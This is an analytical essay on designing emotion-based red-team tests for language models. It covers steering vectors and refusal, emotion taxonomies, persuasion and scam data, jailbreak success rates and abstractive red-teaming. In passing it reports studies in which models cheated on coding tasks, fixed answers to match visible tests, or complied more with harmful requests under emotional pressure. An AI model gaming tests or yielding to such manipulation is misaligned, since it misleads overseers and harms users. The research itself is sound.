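This explanation is incomplete, and Sun and colleagues don't claim it is the only mechanism. By their published averages, refusal words and compliance words differ about three times as much in valence as in arousal, so valence should have had the cleaner effect on refusal, but arousal did. The paper also gives the direction between the two groups as 256°, which is mostly a difference in arousal, but the averages imply about 197°. The agreement tests used multiple-choice questions, so the opening words of a refusal can't explain those results.

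Other mechanisms in the model also affect refusal. Earlier researchers had found a direction that controls refusal much more strongly than the valence-arousal plane does. In Llama, this direction is nearly perpendicular to the plane, at 86.5°.

### Agitated vectors and distressed messages

The steering results don't imply that agitated users are the most likely to weaken a model's refusals, as another test in the same paper shows. Sun and colleagues placed 15 short statements of misfortune, such as bereavement, a house fire and a ruined career, before the requests in their refusal tests. The statements came from the EmotionPrompt line of research. All of them moved Llama towards *lower* arousal as well as lower valence, and the statement with the largest shift increased refusal by 30%.

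The two results are compatible, since in both cases lower arousal went with more refusal. But how alarming a message sounds to people doesn't reliably predict how it changes the model's measured arousal. Many people would call a house fire alarming, but Llama may have treated most of the statements as expressions of despair, which is a calmer state than panic, or the direction may not measure arousal as people understand it. Sun and colleagues don't describe testing matching unemotional statements, so refusal could also have risen because an odd sentence came before the request.

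Another reason for caution is that Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's "angry" vector was active in some refusals of harmful requests, even though anger is an agitated emotion.

Arousal could still explain why stressful stories made Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Sun and colleagues studied, comply with more harmful requests, while distressed openings made it refuse more harmless ones. If so, the stories should move the model up the arousal direction and the openings should move it down. Another team could check this using the existing texts. If the prediction failed, that would be good evidence that the effects of steering don't carry over to messages.

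### Two framings that look alike inside

Conditions with different labels can also be almost the same inside a model. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model, four impossible programming tasks. After its first attempt, the model received one of eight follow-up messages, with framings such as calm, shame, approval and urgency. Usman ran each framing 20 times. The approval and urgency vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.957, although the approval message was about being judged by senior colleagues and the urgency message was about a system failure.

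This may not be a good reason for a developer to drop one of the two conditions. Usman took the activations from the last token of the model's reply, not from the follow-up message, so the vectors may match because the replies ended in similar ways. Usman also subtracted the same calm baseline to compute every vector, so anything unusual about the calm replies would make all the vectors look more alike. The calm message, unlike the urgent one, asked for a truthful, general answer, which may have made the calm replies unusual.

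The size of the internal change predicted behaviour poorly. Urgency produced the largest change, but only three of its 20 replies showed signs of a shortcut, such as fixing the answers to match the visible tests. The "pressure" framing produced the smallest change of the seven, yet 11 of its replies showed such signs. The pressure message openly permitted a narrow shortcut, so permission explains the result better than emotion does. Usman draws a similar conclusion about permission.

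### Appraisals in models' answers

Appraisal theory predicts that a model will separate fear from anger by how it evaluates the situation. *Do Machines Think Emotionally?* (Bhattacharyya, Craig and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called CoRE, which adapts Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study and uses 308 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions. Seven models each rated every scenario on 16 questions about matters such as pleasantness, effort, fairness and responsibility, as if they were in the situation.

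In all seven models, unfairness predicted anger better than unpleasantness did. Effort was the strongest positive predictor of fear, and guilt was associated with responsibility for what had happened. The main component of the ratings was pleasantness and enjoyment in four models, but effort or obstacles in DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT o4-mini. Bhattacharyya and colleagues group all of these under valence, which stretches the term, because a demanding task can be enjoyable.

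The ratings come from the models' answers rather than their activations, so they may only reflect what models have learned about how people describe anger. The 1985 students' ratings were open to the same criticism. The models' ratings still suggest looking for unfairness inside a model. Researchers could compare texts about fair and unfair losses, matched for valence and arousal, and check whether the difference corresponds to a direction in the model's activations that also changes refusals. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* looks for the components that produce each emotion in a model's writing, using input texts free of emotion words. Because it starts from separate emotions, it can't show whether an appraisal such as unfairness would describe the same components better.

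### Displayed distress and internal measures

Internal measures can also show whether the emotion in a model's replies matches what happens inside it. In *Gemma Needs Help* (March 2026), researchers repeatedly told models that their answers were wrong and scored the replies for frustration. Training Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%.

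The researchers tested whether the training had merely hidden the distress by measuring emotion in the model's middle layers. It had fallen there too, even when the model processed highly frustrated text. Training only the late layers (layer 40 onwards) did little to reduce the displayed distress, which also suggests that the successful training changed more than the final choice of words. But the internal measure relies on the model's scores for words, so it may partly track the vocabulary of distress. The trained model also struggled to recover once distress had begun. When it continued replies that were already extremely frustrated, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

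The emotion a model displays can differ from its internal activity in other cases too. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the "desperate" vector in the programming tasks, Claude cheated more often, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. A tester who looked only for emotional language would have missed the cause. So a calm reply to a distressed user does not prove that the distress had no effect on the model.

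### Using internal evidence to design a test

Claude's emotion vectors fit both the categorical and the dimensional description. They differ most in valence and arousal, but these two dimensions account for less than half of the variation, and some vectors affect behaviour in ways that the dimensions don't predict. A tester therefore has no general reason to prefer six categories or two axes, and should check which distinctions the tested model represents.

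That check could improve a suite. If a model's activations on angry and disgusted prompts are almost identical across several baselines, the tester could merge the two conditions and use the saved runs for something else. If the activations on "fear" prompts fall into two groups, one for immediate danger and one for worry, the tester could report two scores instead of one. In both cases the tester would still have to measure refusals, since the largest internal change in Usman's study did not produce the most shortcuts.

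Evidence from inside a model can't show which prompts people will write. Sofroniew and colleagues chose the 171 words and the story topics, and users may never write a message that has the same effect as a steering vector. A model may clearly separate nostalgia from grief, but that matters little for safety if attackers never use nostalgia. They may instead use a mixture of guilt, flattery and urgency that lists of emotions don't include. To learn which prompts people write, testers need records of real conversations and attacks.

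## What do short lists of emotions leave untested?

A suite built on Ekman's six emotions has no condition for guilt, gratitude or loneliness, so a developer can't learn from it how a model responds to them. Such a suite can have poor content validity, the psychologist's term for how well a test samples everything it is meant to cover. A maths exam made up entirely of addition problems has the same fault. It may measure addition perfectly, but a high mark is no evidence that a student can multiply.

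To judge content validity, a tester has to define the domain and then check how well the chosen emotions sample it. "Emotional messages" is too vague a definition because it could mean what upset people write to an assistant or what attackers write to get harmful help, and the emotions in each may be quite different.

The definition also needs to specify whose emotion counts. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues asked raters in *GoEmotions* (2020) which emotions the writer of a text expressed. The labels in *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) instead describe the emotions an argument is meant to evoke in its reader, including pity and guilt. A desperate plea for help expresses desperation but appeals to pity, so the first scheme would label it by the user's emotion and the second by the emotion the user hopes to arouse.

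### Which emotions matter in practice

The evidence on what people express to assistants is patchy. *Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (2025) surveyed software engineers and found that frustration and related emotions, such as annoyance, were the most common (54.6%). Another 27.8% of respondents reported emotions related to sadness, such as disappointment and guilt. The rarer reactions listed in the paper include curiosity, confusion and fear, but not disgust or surprise.

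*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) treats thanks and frustration as separate types of message. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) uses automatic classifiers to look for affectionate or appreciative language and for users who want relief from loneliness. Researchers already track gratitude and loneliness in chatbot use, but neither is on Ekman's list.

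A tester who gives disgust and surprise two of six conditions assumes that they matter as much as fear or anger. The usage data in these studies don't support that assumption, though they don't prove that the two emotions are rare.

A label on the list may also fail to cover the form of an emotion that users express most. An anger condition, for example, may not cover mild frustration, even if testers expect it to. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models that accept speech. Seven detected strong acted anger, but none of the eight reported mild frustration in a voice unless the words also conveyed it. A test using only furious voices would have missed this difference.

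For attacks, fraud against people is a useful source of ideas. Chanenson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, analysed 405 Reddit posts from people seeking help with scams. They grouped the scams by the main emotion that the scammer exploited:

- hope, in 153 posts;
- fear, in 92;
- guilt or the wish to be a good person, in 91;
- trust, in 69.

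They also identified a desire to belong, which appeared in several kinds of scam. Only fear is on Ekman's list. The counts don't show how common each appeal is, because the researchers deliberately sampled a similar number of posts for each type of scam.

Emotional appeals that work on people may not work on models, and some don't work well even on people. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) studied conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. People donated in 32.7% of the 104 conversations where the persuader tried to induce guilt and in 56.0% of the other 913. Persuaders may have turned to guilt when they were already failing, although the association remained after the researchers controlled for the other person's interest and sentiment. A tester can't assume that guilt would raise a model's compliance just because fear did.

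*An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) found that phishing messages based on greed succeeded 66.6% of the time, compared with 41.6% for those based on fear. There were only twelve answers for each, so the difference between eight successes and five could easily be chance. This result is a reason to include greed in a test, but not to rank it above fear.

### How GoEmotions chose its 27 labels

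Demszky and colleagues came closer than most to choosing emotions by sampling a domain. They started with emotions from Cowen and Keltner's video study and made sure to include Ekman's six. Raters then labelled 3,000 Reddit comments and could suggest emotions missing from the list. The team revised the list and repeated the exercise with 2,000 more comments.

According to *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025), the selection began with 56 candidate categories. The researchers dropped labels that raters seldom used, confused with others or found hard to detect, including boredom, doubt and calmness. They added six that raters had suggested or that seemed common in the comments: desire, disappointment, pride, realisation, relief and remorse. The final list has 27 emotions (12 positive, 11 negative and four ambiguous) plus a neutral label.

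Three raters labelled each of the 58,009 comments in the final collection, and two more joined if the first three had no label in common. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of the comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%. The table shows agreement for some labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Label | Agreement (kappa) |
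|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.749 |
| Fear | 0.394 |
| Remorse | 0.358 |
| Sadness | 0.336 |
| Surprise | 0.331 |
| Anger | 0.307 |
| Disgust | 0.241 |
| Embarrassment | 0.218 |
| Nervousness | 0.144 |
| Grief | 0.095 |

Ekman's list leaves out gratitude and remorse, but readers recognise these at least as easily as anger or disgust. Difficulty of recognition is therefore not a good reason to omit them from a test suite. Readers tended to agree more on emotions with obvious marker words, such as "thanks". They agreed least on grief, which was also very rare, with admiration appearing 30 times as often.

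However, Demszky and colleagues sampled short Reddit comments, not messages to an assistant. They reduced the share of common emotions to balance the collection, so their figures don't measure how often people express disgust. They also removed emotions that raters couldn't detect in comments of 3 to 30 tokens, some of which may be clear in a longer conversation.

### Twelve situations, three taxonomies

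The main schemes differ greatly in how they treat seven emotions that could plausibly matter in a conversation with an assistant: guilt, shame, pity, gratitude, loneliness, trust and desperation.

| Scheme | Which of the seven it names | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ekman's six | None | They have no condition unless the tester assigns them to a broader one |
| Plutchik's eight | Trust | Some are blends, such as remorse from sadness and disgust |
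| GoEmotions | Gratitude, with remorse for guilt, embarrassment for shame and caring as the nearest to pity | Loneliness, trust and desperation have no label |
| Valence and arousal quadrants | None | Each has a place but shares it with many other emotions |
| Appraisal patterns | None | The result depends on which evaluations the tester rates |

Plutchik's blends add many emotions to his list, but a tester who gives each prompt only one label can't use them. Remorse, for example, is a blend of sadness and disgust, so the tester would have to count a remorseful prompt under both or create a condition for remorse. Appraisals separate guilt from anger well, because guilty people hold themselves responsible and angry people blame someone else. Loneliness and trust are harder to describe with the six appraisal dimensions that Smith and Ellsworth used in 1985, because none of them concerns closeness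 to other people.

Testers often have to fit situations into a scheme that has no label for them. Demszky and colleagues published rules for converting their 27 labels to Ekman's six. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents that serve emotional customers, counts desperation as a form of fear. The next table applies these rules to twelve invented situations. The quadrants are judgement calls. Guilt, for example, can be quiet or agitated.

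| The user ... | Ekman's six | GoEmotions | Quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| hears an intruder | Fear | Fear | Unpleasant, agitated |
| worries about an exam | Fear | Nervousness | Unpleasant, agitated |
| has run out of money and options | Fear | None | Unpleasant, agitated |
| is furious about a wrong answer | Anger | Anger | Unpleasant, agitated |
| recoils from a picture of a wound | Disgust | Disgust | Unpleasant, agitated |
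| mourns a parent | Sadness | Grief | Unpleasant, calm |
| feels guilty about hurting a friend | Sadness | Remorse | Unpleasant, calm |
| is ashamed of an old mistake | Sadness | Embarrassment | Unpleasant, calm |
| is lonely and wants company | None | None | Unpleasant, calm |
| pities a sick stranger | Happiness | Caring | Unpleasant, calm |
| is grateful for earlier help | Happiness | Gratitude | Pleasant, calm |
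| trusts the assistant completely | None | None | Pleasant, calm |

The schemes then compare as follows.

| | Ekman's six | GoEmotions | Quadrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a label to itself | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Shares a label with another situation | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Has no label | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The quadrants leave nothing out, but only because each one combines many emotions. A high score for "unpleasant, calm" could come from mourning, guilt, shame, loneliness or pity. Ekman's six emotions look fairly complete under the conversion rules, but those rules put every positive label, including caring, under happiness, so a user's pity for a sick stranger counts as happy. Without the rules, Ekman's list covers five of the twelve situations, even if "fear" includes worry and "sadness" includes mourning.

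The counts depend on which situations were chosen, and this set favours emotions missing from the short lists. A set with more kinds of fear and anger would make Ekman's list look better, so the tester needs to define the domain before choosing a taxonomy.

A longer list of emotions can make results less precise, because it divides the same number of prompts into smaller groups. With 2,600 prompts, a test with six conditions has about 433 prompts per condition, and a test with 27 has about 96. If the true attack success rate is 3%, the standard error for each condition is about 0.8 percentage points with six conditions and 1.7 with 27. A tester could add guilt or loneliness without shrinking the groups by replacing a condition that users seldom express.

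### How the list changes the average

Many readers will look only at a suite's average score, which depends on how many categories the taxonomy gives each kind of emotion. Feng and colleagues' speech results showed that regrouping the same replies can change the main finding. Regrouping can also reverse which of two models scores better, as in this invented example.

| Attack success rate | Model A | Model B |
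|---|---|---|
| Fear | 20% | 10% |
| Anger | 12% | 10% |
| Sadness | 8% | 10% |
| Disgust | 8% | 10% |
| Happiness | 4% | 8% |
| **Average of the five conditions** | **10.4%** | **9.6%** |
| **Average of two conditions, unpleasant and pleasant** | **8.0%** | **9.0%** |

Each emotion has the same number of prompts. A suite with four unpleasant emotions and one pleasant one gives unpleasant emotion 80% of the weight, and Model A looks less safe. If the suite combines the four unpleasant emotions into one condition, that condition gets 50% of the weight and Model B looks less safe, even though each model's replies are the same in both calculations.

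Neither weighting is neutral. If *w* is the share of unpleasant messages in the domain, the expected rates are 4 + 8*w* percent for Model A and 8 + 2*w* percent for Model B. Model A is less safe than Model B only if more than two thirds of the messages are unpleasant. Testers can estimate *w* from usage data, or at least report the rate for each condition so that readers can apply their own weights.

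### What attackers do

People who attack models don't usually organise their methods by emotion. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) sorted the methods of 28 interviewed red-teamers into five families, called language, rhetoric, possible worlds, fictionalizing and stratagems. 0DIN's *Categories*, which covers the same five, defines rhetoric as using persuasive techniques and fictionalizing as using invented scenarios. An emotional plea could belong to either family, depending on whether it comes with a story.

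*PrompTrend* is one of the few sources to connect emotion with attacks that people share online. Its researchers collected 198 distinct prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They modified each prompt with 71 techniques and planned to test every version on nine commercial models. The best technique in the psychological category had a 4.9% success rate, compared with 2.7% for an encoding trick.

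The paper describes that 4.9% in two ways. Its results table gives the figure for emotional manipulation alone and lists role-play separately, at 3.5%, but its discussion gives 4.9% for "emotional role-play, persona appeals and similar techniques". The mixture is understandable, because an emotional plea needs a speaker and usually a story. The researchers' explanation for the success mentions stories of personal crisis and dead relatives, which combine emotion, fiction and an assumed identity. The psychological category also includes deference to authority and appeals to scarcity, which need not be emotional.

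The 4.9% therefore doesn't measure how much emotion contributed. Padding a request with harmless text succeeded in 4.4% of trials. With the planned 1,782 trials for each technique, emotional manipulation would have succeeded about nine more times than padding, a difference that could be chance. Each published figure is also for the most successful technique in its category, so the figures don't compare typical psychological attacks with typical encoding attacks. The researchers added the emotional manipulation themselves, so the 4.9% doesn't measure how often emotional prompts succeed as people originally wrote them.

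Persuasion taxonomies show more clearly what usually accompanies emotion. Of the 21 persuasion techniques listed in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025), only the appeal to fear is named after an emotion. Others, such as appeals to authority, false dilemmas and repetition, could be fearful, angry or calm. *Persuasion Index* (2026) divides even appeals to feeling into emotional language, the consequences a message predicts, and how much it draws the reader in. For disinformation, *ExTax* (2026) uses separate taxonomies for persuasion, emotion and the roles people play in a story.

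Emotion-based test suites could label each prompt with both its emotion and its persuasion technique. Testers could then compare a frightened appeal to authority with a calm one, and see whether emotion or technique is the better way to organise the test.

### Emotions in other languages

Translating a test suite doesn't fill its gaps in coverage. Emotion words don't always match across languages, so a translated grief condition could include regret in one language and anxiety in another. A suite first written in English would also leave out any emotion that has no English name.

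The sources for emotion labels offer little help here. All the comments in GoEmotions are in English, and its raters were native English speakers from India. *PrompTrend* collected prompts only from English-language forums, although its techniques included translation into Arabic, French, Russian and Chinese.

The language of a request can also change a model's behaviour without any emotion. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in about 29% of its replies to requests in Russian for a list of Paris's drawbacks for tourists. This happened less often when they replaced Russian with any of five other languages.

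Each language therefore needs its own neutral baseline. Suppose a model complies with 3% of neutral and 6% of fearful requests in English, and with 8% and 10% in another language. Fearful requests succeed more often in the second language, but fear raises compliance by only two percentage points there, compared with three in English. Native speakers should also write and sort some of the prompts, so that the conditions reflect distinctions in their own language.

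### Emotion that builds over many turns

Most tests so far put the emotion in a single message or in a text before it. In real conversations, a user may begin calmly, grow frustrated as the assistant misunderstands, and become desperate many messages later. A list of emotions cannot represent this change, because "fear" could describe the first message, the last, or all of them.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, simulated this kind of build-up. They extracted user profiles from 298 existing dialogues on ethically sensitive subjects, and had a language model play each user against five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The simulated user moved through five phases:

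1. introducing a morally difficult situation with some detachment or confusion;
2. judging others and avoiding responsibility;
3. expressing blame, disdain or frustration;
4. challenging the assistant directly;
5. restating the original position with weariness or indifference.

Breakdowns became more likely as the emotion escalated. Some chatbots repeated the same refusal, ignored the user's rising anger, or offered formulaic sympathy followed by a lecture. A Llama 3 model given extra training in emotional support scored higher than the original for empathy (6.81 against 6.47 out of 10), but lower for ethical guidance (6.38 against 6.58).

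The design can't show that emotion caused the breakdowns, because the later phases also contain more provocation and more excuses for bad behaviour, and the conversation is longer by then. GPT-4o scored the replies, and its scores for ethical guidance correlated only modestly with human ratings (0.34). The chatbots are also several generations old.

A better test would end several conversations with the same request and vary only what came before. In the first version, the user would grow steadily more distressed. In the second, the user would be equally distressed throughout, and in the third, the user would calmly report the same events over the same number of turns. If the model complied more often after the first version than after the other two, the growing distress would be the likely cause.

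The simulated user also affects the results. Singh and colleagues tested agents in conversations of up to 164 turns, with 22 emotions from five families based on Ekman's *Atlas of Emotions*. The list includes desperation but not surprise, guilt or gratitude. A model chose each user's emotion based on the task, so the mix doesn't come from observed customers. Coverage is also uneven, with 16 of the 22 emotions in the airline tasks but only two in the basketball tasks. The model GLM-5.3 completed 66.5% of tasks in all three attempts when one language model played the users, but only 31.7% when another did. Although this test measures whether agents finish tasks, not whether they refuse harmful requests, the results of an emotion-based red-team test could also depend on which model simulates the users. Testers should therefore repeat such a test with at least two simulators.

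### Finding categories instead of choosing them

All these schemes require someone to decide in advance which emotions to test. Abstractive red-teaming, which Rahn and colleagues developed in an Anthropic research programme, instead searches for the kinds of message that cause a model to misbehave. In a summary Anthropic published in March 2026, Rahn and colleagues explain that fixed sets of prompts miss rare failures, while methods that optimise a single prompt tend to find wording no real user would type. They search for categories of message broad enough to occur in ordinary use but specific enough to cause failures reliably.

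The method has four steps.

1. A language model describes ten attributes of each of 1.4 million user messages from public collections. The attributes cover tone, style, content and format.
2. The researchers train one model to produce realistic combinations of attributes, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles", and another to write messages that fit them.
3. They send messages from each category to the model under test. A scoring model rates how badly each reply breaks a chosen principle, such as not encouraging illegal behaviour.
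4. A search program looks for categories with higher average scores. One version trains the category writer to produce them, and the other repeatedly asks a language model what the worst messages have in common.

The researchers can also filter out messages that openly ask for bad behaviour. They applied the method to seven models and 12 principles. Requests to list useful items for surviving prison led GPT-4.1-Mini to recommend illegal weapons, and requests for a casual essay in Chinese about the Spring Festival led Claude Sonnet 4 to reminisce about a childhood in China. The search found higher-scoring categories than random sampling in every comparison.

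The examples that Rahn and colleagues highlight concern topic, language and format rather than the user's feelings. Emotion may still matter, since their principles covered matters such as racism and claims to have a body, not compliance with requests like those in AdvBench. Because tone is among the attributes, a similar search aimed at harmful compliance could find emotional categories if they mattered. One might be "the user is ashamed and asks for secrecy", which isn't on any of the standard lists. But the researchers used only the first message of each conversation, so this version of the method can't find emotions that build over time.

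Rahn and colleagues also removed or replaced one attribute of a category at a time and measured how often the failure still occurred. Emotion suites need this check. If a search found that frightened, urgent requests about medicines caused harmful replies, a tester could remove the fear and keep the urgency and the topic. An unchanged failure rate would mean that the fear had not contributed to the failures.

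The method's results aren't comparable across models or principles. Each search produces categories suited to one model and one principle, so two models may get entirely different lists. Each principle also has its own scoring model, so a score of 5 for racism isn't equivalent to a score of 5 for illegal activity. Because the search targets the worst categories, its results also don't measure how often a model fails in general.

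Testers could make results partly comparable again by using the search to choose the conditions, then giving every model the same new messages from those conditions along with matched neutral ones. They would have to search on all the models they plan to compare. If the conditions came only from Model A's failures, Model A would probably look worse than Model B simply because the test was built around its weaknesses.
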